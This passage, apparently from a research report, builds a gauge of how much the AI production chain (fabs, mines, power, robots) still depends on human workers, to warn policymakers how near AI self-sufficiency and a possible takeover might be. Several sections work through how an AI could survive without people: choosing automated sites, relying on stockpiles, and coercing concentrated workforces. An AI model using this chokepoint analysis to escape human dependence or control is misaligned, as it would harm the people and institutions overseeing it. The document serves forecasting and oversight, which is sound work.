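A hypothetical chain might have 1,000 large sites with 500 people on duty at each and 50,000 small sites with four at each, for a total of 700,000. If automation reached 99%, the large sites would need five people each (5,000) and the small sites one each (50,000), for a total of 55,000. This is more than 1% of the original 700,000, or 7,000, because a small site can't be staffed by a fraction of a person. Filling those 55,000 posts around the clock would take about 260,000 employees.

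Traveling technicians could greatly reduce the number of people on duty. If one person could look after ten of the small sites, the total would fall from 55,000 to 10,000. Whether this works depends on how long a site can wait for a technician. A wind turbine can wait a day, but a blocked crusher may stop a whole mine until someone clears it. Rio Tinto's workers already fly in for several days at a time, so nobody has to live near the mine. But they still have to be there during their shifts, and somebody has to fly and maintain the planes.

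An AI that needed to survive could also use fewer sites. The world has hundreds of copper mines, and AI needs only a small part of their output, so the AI could choose a few that were highly automated and close together. Lee's argument is stronger for materials with few sources. Mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon for wafers. If one task there still needed a person, an AI could not avoid the problem by switching to another mine, though it might use stockpiles or develop a substitute.

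Scattered workers also give people more protection than the same number in one place, because they are harder to coerce. Guarding 10,000 people in one industrial city is much easier than guarding them at thousands of mines, substations and ports. The cameras and earpieces that Cotra imagines would make distance matter less, though. Lee's argument would be much weaker if general-purpose robots could do the remaining task at each site.

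### Metrics and who has the data

For mining, the best broad metric is people per million tonnes moved, including contractors and remote staff. Roy Hill's trucks had moved about 250 million tonnes when Global Mining Review reported on their full conversion to autonomous operation, and roughly a year later the total had doubled. That is about 3 million tonnes per truck per year, but we can't convert it to people per million tonnes without the mine's average workforce over the same period. The metric can also improve when a copper mine digs through more waste rock to reach poorer ore, because it moves more tonnes per worker while producing no more copper. Such a mine should also report people per tonne of finished metal.

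The count of remote operators per vehicle should include everyone needed to staff the post around the clock. By that count, Rio Tinto's one controller per 25 trucks is about one employee per five trucks. People who drive remotely should be listed in a separate column from those who supervise.

The most informative metric for both sectors is the share of breakdowns fixed without a person on site. The data should separate breakdowns that software fixed alone from those that a remote worker fixed, and should include the type of fault and how long the vehicle was stopped.

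Some of the data are already public. The US mine regulator, MSHA, publishes *Mining Industry Accident, Injuries, Employment, and Production Data*, with preliminary figures up to the first quarter of 2026. American railroads report their employment to a federal regulator every month. Ports publish the number of containers they handle, and the employers' association on the US West Coast publishes dockworkers' hours, so one can calculate hours per container there.

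GlobalData publishes its total for driverless mine trucks for free but sells the mine-by-mine figures. Usually only the operator and its equipment suppliers know how many remote interventions and breakdowns there are. Technicians at the Bagdad mine are already supposed to document why trucks stopped, so a regulator could ask the mine for totals from records it should have.

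## Tracking the robots that could take over the remaining work

The work people still do is similar throughout the AI production chain. Much of it is occasional repairs and recoveries, such as replacing a failed pump in a fab or clearing a blocked crusher at a mine. Each of these jobs is rare at any one site and a little different every time, so it seldom pays to build a special machine for it. A general-purpose robot could spread its cost over all of them.

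Robots therefore need their own reading. A better driverless truck doesn't help automate a fab, but a robot that could replace an unfamiliar pump in a fab could probably do the same in a power plant. Such a robot might reduce the required workforce in many sectors at about the same time, after years in which the sector readings had hardly changed. Coefficient Giving considers progress in robotics directly relevant to estimating how close AI systems are to sustaining a takeover, and says that almost nobody is working out what roboticists' findings imply for AI's self-sufficiency.

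### How quickly production could grow

The research group Epoch AI has made the most detailed estimates of robot production. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated how many robots of five types the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
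| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly robot vacuums | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

Factories would make about 75 million humanoid robots in 2031 if the trend continued. Denain and Rivière treat that figure as much more speculative than the others. Output is easy to keep doubling while it grows from a few hundred robots to a few thousand, and most buyers want today's humanoids for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more, because companies buy quadrupeds for inspection and security work. However, a quadruped without an arm can find a leaking pipe but can't fix it.

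They then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They compared this with past surges in demand, such as those for fighter planes and synthetic rubber in the Second World War and for drones in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied output's annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If the leap in ability came at the end of 2027, with factories making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that rate every nine months, output would already be growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The surge would raise that factor to between 3.5 and 5.5, and three years later output would be roughly 10 to 30 million a year.

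They also looked at what would run short. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The fairly simple humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no one else bought any.

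Denain and Rivière judge that 1.5–3 million humanoid robots a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, allowing for the time needed to build factories and expand gear production. They consider 5–10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These figures could be too low, because they assume that ordinary people manage the expansion and leave out any help from robots in building robots.

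They could also be too high for the robots that matter most here. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers adopted such complex hands, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. Denain and Rivière are not very worried about this, because robots with simpler hands can work in warehouses and light manufacturing. Repair work may require more complex hands, though.

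Because gears are in short supply, gear makers have to expand before robot makers can produce millions of humanoids. Observers who track new gear factories might therefore get up to a year's notice of that increase in production.

### Shipments in 2026

Humanoid production has continued to grow quickly. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000 (Infox.ru, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). Counterpoint expects over 50,000 for the year, about three times the 2025 figure. At that rate, shipments double every seven months or slightly longer, which is a little slower than Epoch's trend. If this pace continues, in about two years shipments would reach 500,000 a year, the most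 that current gear output allows.

Other firms' counts for the first half vary widely. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports nearly 25,000, a count from the research firm IDC. IDC's growth rate of 432% is far above Counterpoint's of nearly 300%, although their totals are fairly close, because only about 5,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2025 and a disagreement over a few hundred of them changes the percentage a lot. Anyone using these data should use one firm's count throughout.

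How the robots are used matters more. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half were for entertainment, research or producing training data, and about 19% were for serving or guiding visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Even in the third quarter, industrial and warehouse use was still mostly trials, while shops, amusement parks and public transport accounted for most of the growth. Robots that greet visitors don't reduce the number of people AI depends on, so the reading should use the industrial figure. A count of the robots that do repairs would be better, but nobody publishes one.

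IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, about a third of the lowest figure that Epoch considers clearly achievable. The two figures are compatible because IDC is predicting actual shipments, while Epoch estimated how many humanoids factories could build if demand were almost unlimited.

### What robots can do reliably

Two months before the production study, Epoch published *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), which assesses how well robots do 14 concrete tasks. Rivière and Denain judged the best robot for each task, whatever its shape, but excluded robots that follow a script or have a remote operator. They considered reliability, speed, cost and "transfer", meaning whether a robot can cope with objects and places not in its training. They then placed each task at one of five stages, from early research to full commercial use. The six tasks below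 are the most relevant to industrial work.

| Task | Stage in February 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up items of varying weight and fragility | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable in warehouses |
| Inspect pipes and cables underwater | Commercial use | Several years of paid work |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Works in the lab | About 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
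| Connect cables inside a PC case | Serious limits in the lab | Robots can use ports on the outside, but none had tried the full task |
| Insert small objects precisely | Serious limits in the lab | Usually three to five times slower than people, on objects from training |
| Assemble unfamiliar furniture | Early research | One robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |

Repair resembles the tasks robots do worst. A technician replacing a pump may have to reach into a cramped space, disconnect cables, undo several kinds of fastener and fit a part that looks slightly different from the last one. Robots are much better at moving around, partly because small errors matter less. A robot can cross a room while 10 cm off course, but it can't grasp a glass with that much error.

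Some robots have progressed since February. Infox.ru reports that robots from the Chinese company Galbot have gone from trials to regular operation in pharmacies. Counterpoint Research describes groups of another company's humanoids working on production lines for electronics and car parts. However, none of these deployments involves repair work.

In July, the trade publication Maintenance World (2026) argued that Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid already has the strength and reach for many maintenance jobs. It can lift 50 kg briefly and 30 kg for longer, and it works at temperatures from −20°C to 40°C. Strength is therefore probably not the main obstacle, but these specifications don't show whether Atlas could find a fault and fix it.

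### Success without help

The most useful measure of ability is how often a robot completes a whole job, without help, in a place that is new to it. Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new tasks and settings the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations use robots trained for one task in one setting. One exception is a company's robot that folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a home it had not been in before.

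Completing a whole job is much harder than completing one step. If a repair has 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 95% of the time, it will finish 36% of repairs (0.95²⁰). It will finish 82% if it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and 98% if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. This calculation assumes that one failed step ruins the job. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again could do much better, so tests should record recoveries as well as failures.

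Anyone tracking these robots should also record any help they get from people. One company whose robots clean campuses and offices acknowledges that remote operators had to handle many unusual cases. Shimel (2026), in *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*, suggests judging humanoids by whether customers keep paying for useful work "without a human quietly standing behind the curtain."

Such tests are expensive because they require real robots and someone to reset the scene after each attempt. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends tournaments such as RoboArena, in which volunteers compare pairs of robot control programs and the programs are rated like chess players. This reduces the number of trials, but a rating only shows which program is better, and the best one might still be unable to replace a pump. The ratings can also be manipulated. The same blog's *What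 Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as judges and then often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. To measure dependence on people, testers would need to give robots the same repair jobs each year, at sites the robots' makers did not choose.

### Breakdowns and repairs

A robot that can do a repair may still break down too often to replace the technician. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee says he thinks a good robot's output and cost are fairly predictable once factories are making it, but reliability is not. He recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

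The number of technicians needed depends directly on the hours between failures. Suppose a million robots each break down once a week, as in Lee's elbow-motor example, and each repair takes a technician five hours. The robots would need about 714,000 hours of repair a day, which is work for roughly 143,000 technicians if each works an average of five hours per calendar day. If each robot broke down once a year instead, about 2,700 technicians would be enough.

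Robot makers would have to supply the data for such a calculation. Rivière and Denain give success rates for many tasks, but not the average time between hardware failures. The closest evidence in their assessment is a 24-hour run in which a robot folded more than 850 napkins without human help. The result is encouraging for the software, but the run was far too short to show how long the motors last.

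Breakdowns would matter less if robots could repair other robots. If they did 95% of the repairs in the example with weekly breakdowns, the number of technicians would fall from 143,000 to about 7,000. Even if the robots took four times as long as people, each would need 20 hours of repair for every 140 hours it worked, so the fleet would spend only about 14% of its time on repairs. The robots would still need spare parts, which people or machines would have to make.

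Lee concedes that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could get by with robots that broke down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them. Frequent breakdowns are therefore a stronger reason to expect companies to be slow to buy robots than to think an AI could not survive with them.

There is little sign yet of robots doing this work. In 2019, as IEEE reported, University of Tokyo researchers taught a robot to tighten its own screws, but they had to give it a digital model showing where every screw was, and it could not tell which were loose. In September 2026 the Japanese company GMO introduced an "ambulance" for humanoids, which carries a human engineer to the broken robot (Ghoshal, 2026, *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids*).

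Lee also doubts that manufacturers know how to make anything that heals like a cut finger. *How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient* (Dam, 2026) describes grippers and artificial tendons that can recover from damage, so Lee may be too pessimistic about soft parts. A worn-out motor would still need replacing. Some robots can keep working with a jammed motor or a missing limb, which gives a repair crew more time.

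NASA kept funding the humanoid maker Apptronik partly because humanoid robots might one day maintain equipment on the Moon or Mars while nobody is there. A robot that could do this for years without replacement parts from Earth would be strong evidence that AI could manage without human repair crews.

### Cost per working hour

How quickly companies buy robots will depend largely on cost. Binder imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour. It would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

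This is optimistic for present robots, which Rivière and Denain found are typically three to ten times slower than people. A robot that is four times slower and works 20 hours a day does as much in a day as a person does in five hours, which is worth $150. It would take 200 days to pay for itself, not counting electricity and repairs. Figure's humanoid, which costs about $130,000, would take nearly two and a half years. Buying a robot makes sense only if it lasts longer than its payback time, so cost and durability need to be reported together.

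The cost of robots is a poor measure of what an AI could do with them in an emergency, because an AI trying to keep its power supply running would use them even at a loss. Cheap robots matter because companies would install many of them before an emergency.

### Hands or control

Roboticists and forecasters disagree about whether robots mainly lack good bodies or good control. In Cotra and Lee, Clara Collier takes an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks to argue that human touch is so sophisticated that robots don't yet have sensors able to record the signals that guide a person's hands. If so, nobody can collect that data to teach AI dexterity. *Physical AI* (VerWey 2026) gives this some support, citing financial analysts who list touch sensors among the few humanoid parts not yet ready for mass production. Collier also mentions a common reply that robots may not need humanlike touch. Self-driving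 cars make up for imperfect cameras with lidar and radar, and robots might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared.

Binder thinks control is the bottleneck. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but someone had to program every movement. Machines controlled by people have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also built structures underwater and performed surgery. He also points out that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

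The split hook is a good but incomplete answer to Brooks, because its users can often feel the tension in the cable that opens it, and most have another hand to help. The remote-controlled machines are strong evidence that a robot body can do skilled work, but much weaker evidence about its durability, because people were available to maintain them.

Recent results suggest that better control helps even when the hardware stays the same. The AI company Anthropic tested how well its Claude models supervise a separate program that turns camera images and instructions into arm movements. Earlier models interfered so much that the program lost most of its performance. The best current models avoid most of that loss and help with tasks the program cannot do alone, but the program still performs better unsupervised on tasks it can do.

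Robot control might also improve quickly if companies gathered more training data. Coefficient Giving concludes that data is probably the main constraint, citing an Epoch finding that the largest models for robotic manipulation use only about 1% as much computing power for training as leading AI models in other fields.

Cotra leans toward Binder's view but wants to see a graph of how robotic hands are improving. She also wonders whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million, because the answer would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. Lee thinks hands might matter less if robots were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

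A fairly simple test could help show whether a robot is limited by its control or its hardware. A skilled technician would operate the robot remotely and try to replace a pump. If the technician succeeded and an AI controlling the same robot failed, the problem would be control. If both failed, the problem would probably be the robot's body or sensors. Repeating the test every year would show which was improving.

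### Humanoids or any machine that does the work

Cotra and Lee also disagree about which machines to count. Lee considers humanoids a "canary in the coal mine." He expects specialized robots to stay cheaper and to leave a small share of each job to people, so rapid progress in robotics without many humanoids would suggest to him that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count any automation that takes over more of the production chain, though she allows that the last tasks might require humanoids or something more exotic.

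This difference contributes to very different forecasts. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to hundreds of millions of affordable robots.

Evidence from mining supports Lee so far, since driverless trucks replaced drivers but left nearly all the repair jobs. But his focus on humanoids seems too narrow. Rivière and Denain found that the human shape is rarely the best one for industrial tasks, and Binder expects companies to redesign their plants once the workers are machines, for example by attaching tools directly to robotic arms. A fab designed this way might need no humanoids. It would be better to count robots by the range of jobs they can do than by whether they have legs.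 Even the humanoid figures aren't clearly limited to robots with legs, since Counterpoint's report on them includes a Galbot model with two arms and wheels.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A fab or mine loses its last repair jobs while using only specialized machines | Cotra is right to count any automation |
| Staffing falls for years, then levels off at the same few jobs on every site | Specialized machines leave a last 1%, as Lee expects |
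| Companies use humanoids for a growing share of industrial jobs | Self-sufficiency could come much sooner than Lee predicts |
| General-purpose robot skills stagnate for two or three years | Cotra's forecast is too early, at least if AI needs robots |
| Output rises quickly but robots still break down every few weeks | Lee is right that reliability is harder to improve than production |

Lee has said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have risen from about 16,000 in 2025 to more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. But he also says that people could get a lot of value from cheap, reliable robots with poor hands, and most of the new humanoids are not yet doing that kind of work. About 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026. It would be much stronger evidence against him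 if 40,000 went there in the first half of 2028 and their owners kept them running after the trials ended.

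## Combining the readings and estimating the warning time

Policymakers would probably want one number for the whole AI production chain and an estimate of how long they have to act on it. Averaging the readings for fabs, grids, mines and freight could mislead them, because the chain needs all of these. The average could be close to 100% when the chain would still produce nothing without people.

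### Averages and minimums

Suppose a chain has ten essential stages. Nine would produce just as much if their workers left, but the tenth, which purifies silicon, would stop at once. The stages would keep 90% of their output on average, even though the chain would produce nothing. The average share of tasks automated would be even more misleading, at 98% if machines did 80% of the tasks in the tenth stage.

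The minimum avoids this mistake. If stage i could produce a share sᵢ of its normal output without people, the chain could produce at most the smallest of these shares, which here is zero. But the minimum gives almost no warning. It is zero today, would still be zero with nine stages fully automated, and would rise only when the last stage reached adequacy, the point at which machines alone can produce something. It also depends heavily on a single judgment. If engineers were 90% sure that the tenth stage still needed people, there would be a 10% chance that the chain was already independent, even though the published minimum was zero.

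Counting the stages that still need people gives earlier warning than the minimum, because the count would fall from ten to one while the minimum stayed at zero. But the count depends on how finely someone divides the chain, since a fab could be one stage or several hundred. The required workforce doesn't depend on this, because a fab needs the same number of people however many stages it is divided into. However, it hides small groups that nobody can replace, like the three lens grinders, so it should appear with a list of the stages that would stop without people.

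### Adding stockpiles

A stage that stops doesn't halt the data centers immediately if they have stocks of what it makes. Let tᵢ be how long stage i would run unattended, and bᵢ how long the data centers could then continue on those stocks. If everyone disappeared, the data centers would stop after

T = min(tᵢ + bᵢ)

The times below are invented, but they roughly fit what we know about each sector.

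| Stage | Runs unattended for | Data centers then continue for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 3 days | 2 days, on diesel | 5 days |
| Data center cooling | 60 days | No time | 60 days |
| Chip fabs | 1 day | 5 years, on installed chips | 5 years |
| Quartz mines | No time | 6 years, on stocks of quartz and then installed chips | 6 years |

The average of the four totals is almost three years, but the data centers would stop after five days.

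If an AI had its own automated power supply, the total would rise from 5 days to 60. If robots could also maintain the cooling, it would rise to about five years. That could be long enough in RAND's extinction scenario, even if the AI could not make any chips.

The calculation should include only stocks that machines can use by themselves, so it should exclude spare chips that a technician has to install.

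### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model of the US economy around tasks that limit everything else, which economists call weak links. In a simplified version of their formula, total output is

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the output of task i and αᵢ is its weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is very large, Y is simply the weighted average. As σ approaches zero, Y approaches the minimum. Jones and Tonetti mainly use 0.3, which is much closer to the minimum. If we apply the formula to the ten-stage chain, with equal weights and nine stages at full output, we get:

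| Output of the tenth stage | Average | Total output if σ = 0.3 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 86% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 26% | 10% |
| 1% | 90% | 3% | 1% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, people or machines can do each task, and companies automate a task once machines become cheaper. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. But no major sector could yet produce anything without people, so production can still depend completely on people even when machines do an average of 81% of tasks.

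Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at their historical rate, but only at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, because the tasks that people still did would have limited total output.

The 87% is much less certain than the general point. It ranges from 57% to 134% depending on σ, and a figure above 100% means productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti also measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list each sector's tasks and judge when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement." If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They mark the paper as preliminary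 and warn that the numbers may change.

Their simulations suggest that economic growth would be a poor gauge of dependence. In one simulation, machines eventually take over every task, while in another, 3% of tasks always need people. If automation continues roughly as it has in the past, growth in the two is indistinguishable for about 75 years. During that time, an economist looking only at GDP could not tell whether the last tasks that need people were about to be automated or would always need them.

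*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of its dangers sooner, because breaking one link can do a lot of damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before AI could run a mine.

### Growth while people are still essential

Weak links limit growth much less if workers can move to them. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and the output of the remaining tasks stayed the same, total output would rise by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or about 3.6 if σ is 0.3. Binder instead assumes that workers freed from the other tasks would move to the remaining ones. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

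Suppose a company has 1,000 people doing 20 tasks, with 50 people on each. Machines take over 19 of the tasks, and the 950 people who did them retrain for the last one. That task now has 20 times as many workers, so it can support 20 times the output. The company still employs 1,000 people and would still produce nothing without them.

However, the workforce required for the original output has fallen from 1,000 to 50. An AI that needed only that output could do without 95% of the workers, even though total employment has not changed. This is another reason to calculate the required workforce for a fixed amount of computing.

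Binder expects that by the time the economy had grown 20-fold, someone would probably have found a way to automate the last tasks. If so, growth would help end the dependence. But this is a prediction about research, and the input-output tables behind his growth estimates can't test it.

### How much time a trend leaves

If a quantity grows at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a given level is

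time = doubling time × log₂(level needed / level now)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Denain and Rivière estimated that factories made 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If AI could do without human workers once factories made 10 million a year, production would have to grow 625-fold to reach that point, which takes about 9.3 doublings.

| Robots needed per year | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 years |
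|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.0 years | 6.0 years | 18 years |
| 10 million | 4.6 years | 9.3 years | 28 years |
| 100 million | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | 38 years |

The target of 10 million robots is an assumption, but its size is reasonable. The earlier estimate of the chain's workforce was 3–38 million jobs, and a robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day does about as much as one employee. The target could be far too high if specialized machines did most of the work, or if the AI settled for a smaller population. It would be meaningless if no robot could do a necessary repair such as replacing a pump, because adding more robots wouldn't help.

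The result is not very sensitive to the target. Raising the target tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, or 20 months if production doubles every six months. The doubling time matters much more, and it is easier to measure.

The number of doublings left also depends on the starting level. Counterpoint Research expects companies to ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026, which leaves 7.6 doublings. But only about 4,000 went to factories and warehouses in the first half of the year. If we count only those, at a rate of 8,000 a year, 10.3 doublings remain.

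All these figures overstate the warning time, which starts only when someone acts on a reading. If governments waited until production reached 1 million a year, it would be 3.3 doublings away from 10 million, or 20 months at six months per doubling. If the statistics also came out nine months late, governments would have 11 months.

### How fast growth could become

The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but growth could accelerate once robots help to build robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which describes itself as a rough research note, divides this process into three stages:

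- AI directs human workers.
- Robots replace the workers, and factories without people build more robots and more factories.
- Very small machines build copies of themselves and much else (nanotechnology).

Forethought guesses that AI directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. Each worker would become about twice as productive, better management would roughly triple output, and people who lost office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Measured dependence on human workers might rise at first because more people would be doing physical work, even though the skill needed of each worker would already be falling.

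Using two methods, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would initially double in about a year once they can do all the physical work.

One estimate compares the value factories add each year with the physical capital they use. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note misprints both figures as billions). If all that output were new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Good AI management might cut this doubling time by a factor of two to four. After adjustments, Forethought estimates that it would be about a year or less.

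The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would do three times as much work by running day and night, and that skilled AI control would double that, making its work worth $240,000 a year. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories, and to build them quickly, would raise the doubling time to one or two years, but removing the cost of human office work might bring it back to about one year.

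Forethought puts less weight on the payback method, which seems right. At a quarter of human speed, which is typical of present robots, the same robot would earn $30,000 a year and need more than three years to pay for itself. Forethought's conclusion varies from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Either would be much faster than the latest doubling of the world's robots, which took six years.

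The doubling time could then shrink. Products usually become cheaper as companies make more of them, and Forethought uses this pattern to estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate of annual production doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take a year each, the next three six months each, and the next three only three months each. Production would grow from 16,000 robots a year to 10 million in 5.3 years instead of 9.3. The increase from 1 million to 10 million would take less than ten months instead of 3.3 years, so a government that waited for clear evidence of mass production would lose most of its warning time.

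Binder also arrives at about a year, using US input-output tables for 402 industries. He combines them with a method that the mathematician John von Neumann devised for finding the fastest rate at which a whole economy can expand. In its basic form, the economy has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

As before, x is each industry's output and A lists the materials and services it uses up. D lists the equipment that wears out, B lists the equipment and buildings each industry needs per unit of yearly output, and g is the growth rate. Consumers get nothing, because all spare output becomes new equipment.

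In a hypothetical economy with one industry, each unit of equipment makes one unit of output a year. Of this, 0.2 units are used as materials and 0.1 units replace worn-out equipment. The remaining 0.7 units become new equipment, so the growth rate g is 0.7 per year and the economy doubles in about one year (ln 2 / 0.7).

Binder assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do and can control machines well enough to do the physical work. He allows no new technology and keeps the production methods of 2017, which he considers conservative because companies designed those methods around human workers. His other assumptions matter more for the speed:

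| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| The economy reinvests everything | About 1 year |
| Construction takes a realistic time | Well under 2 years |
| The economy reinvests only half | 20 months |
| The economy burns no fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Growth starts from the present economy | Several years for the first doubling |

The last row is the most useful for a gauge. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to start growing at the maximum rate. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Observers would therefore probably see a surge in robots and machine tools well before a comparable increase in electricity generation.

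Binder responds to objections about raw materials by arguing that mining is only about 1% of output, so growth would slow only a little even if ore became much more expensive. He says cheap oil would run out, but other energy sources could replace it. He doubts that regulation could stop the process everywhere, since any country that allowed the robots would become far richer than its neighbors.

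His reply about slow adoption is less helpful here. He calls a few years' delay "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive. That is reasonable if the question is whether rapid growth will ever happen, but a few years could be most of the time available to someone who needs to respond.

Chips are another possible weakness. Input-output tables don't show which suppliers have no substitute, so a lithography machine that takes years to build would have little effect on the calculated growth rate, even though it could limit the growth of AI itself.

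The agreement between Binder and Forethought is weaker evidence than it looks. Forethought credits Binder as one of the people who suggested its comparison of output with physical capital. Both estimates also start from a world where machines can already do everything, so a one-year doubling time describes how fast machine industry could grow once it no longer needs people, not how long it will take to reach that point.

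Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, expects even less time. According to Rodriguez, he thinks superintelligent AI could create a robot economy in months by converting car factories, much as governments converted civilian industry in wartime. Production would then jump, so the doubling formula would fail, but orders for gear-making machinery might still give some warning.

### Whether the gauge would move in time

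The gauge's usefulness would depend on whether self-sufficient AI is likely within ten years, as Cotra expects, or closer to 50 years away, which is Lee's median. In Cotra and Lee, Lee also gives a 10–20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient. Cotra's forecast depends on companies automating physical production and software at the same time, and on AI becoming much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. Lee's forecast is based mainly on how slowly physical technology has spread in the past.

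We can compare both forecasts with present trends by assuming that the required workforce is 20 million, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, and that AI becomes nearly independent when that workforce falls to 1,000. That is a 20,000-fold fall, or 14.3 halvings. The workforce would have to shrink by 63% a year to get there in ten years, or by 18% a year to get there in 50.

None of the available measures is falling that fast. TSMC's technicians per wafer of capacity fell by about 4% in 2025, and at that rate they would halve every 17 years. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in US private business each year, which would halve them every 41 years. Automation would therefore have to speed up a lot to match even Lee's median forecast. But both figures are weak evidence. The first covers a single year at one company, the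 second relies on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, and neither includes the general-purpose robots that Cotra and Lee are arguing about.

A steady fall is also unlikely. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI to automate its own research first. She guesses that within a couple of years AI systems will be able to advance the field without people. About two years later, she expects them to matter more than the human researchers, and within another year she expects people to only slow them down. The resulting AI would learn physical skills quickly. After that, she thinks, automating the production chain would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

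On that schedule, the physical readings might change little for five years. The required workforce would then have to halve about every four months to reach 1,000 people by the tenth year. Annual statistics would show perhaps four or five large drops, and the later ones might come too late to be useful.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Likely first sign | AI does its own research | A robot prototype has the abilities of a human worker |
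| Yearly fall in the required workforce | 63% over ten years, or 86% if it starts after five | 18% over 50 years |
| Warning from physical readings | A few years at most | Probably ten years or more |

The gauge would work best under Lee's forecast, although people would need it least in that scenario. It would give much more warning, because robot counts and staffing data could reveal the trend during the 10 to 20 years he expects between a working prototype and mass use.

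Early readings might not show which forecast is right. Cotra expects robots to take over more of the chain's tasks in the next few years, so if staffing per unit of output had barely changed by 2030, that would count against her forecast. It would not count heavily, because she expects most of the physical change to come after research is automated. Progress in AI research should therefore appear beside the physical readings, even though it does not directly measure how much of the chain's work still needs people.

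Weighting the two forecasts equally gives a more than 25% chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years. Nearly all of that probability comes from Cotra's forecast, under which the physical readings provide the least warning.

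## When the gauge misleads

A low reading on the gauge means that the AI production chain still needs a great many people. But an AI could take over even if it couldn't run the chain alone, or if only a small part of the chain still worked. A high reading can also mislead, because many machines that replace workers don't give any AI more power.

### Takeover with human workers

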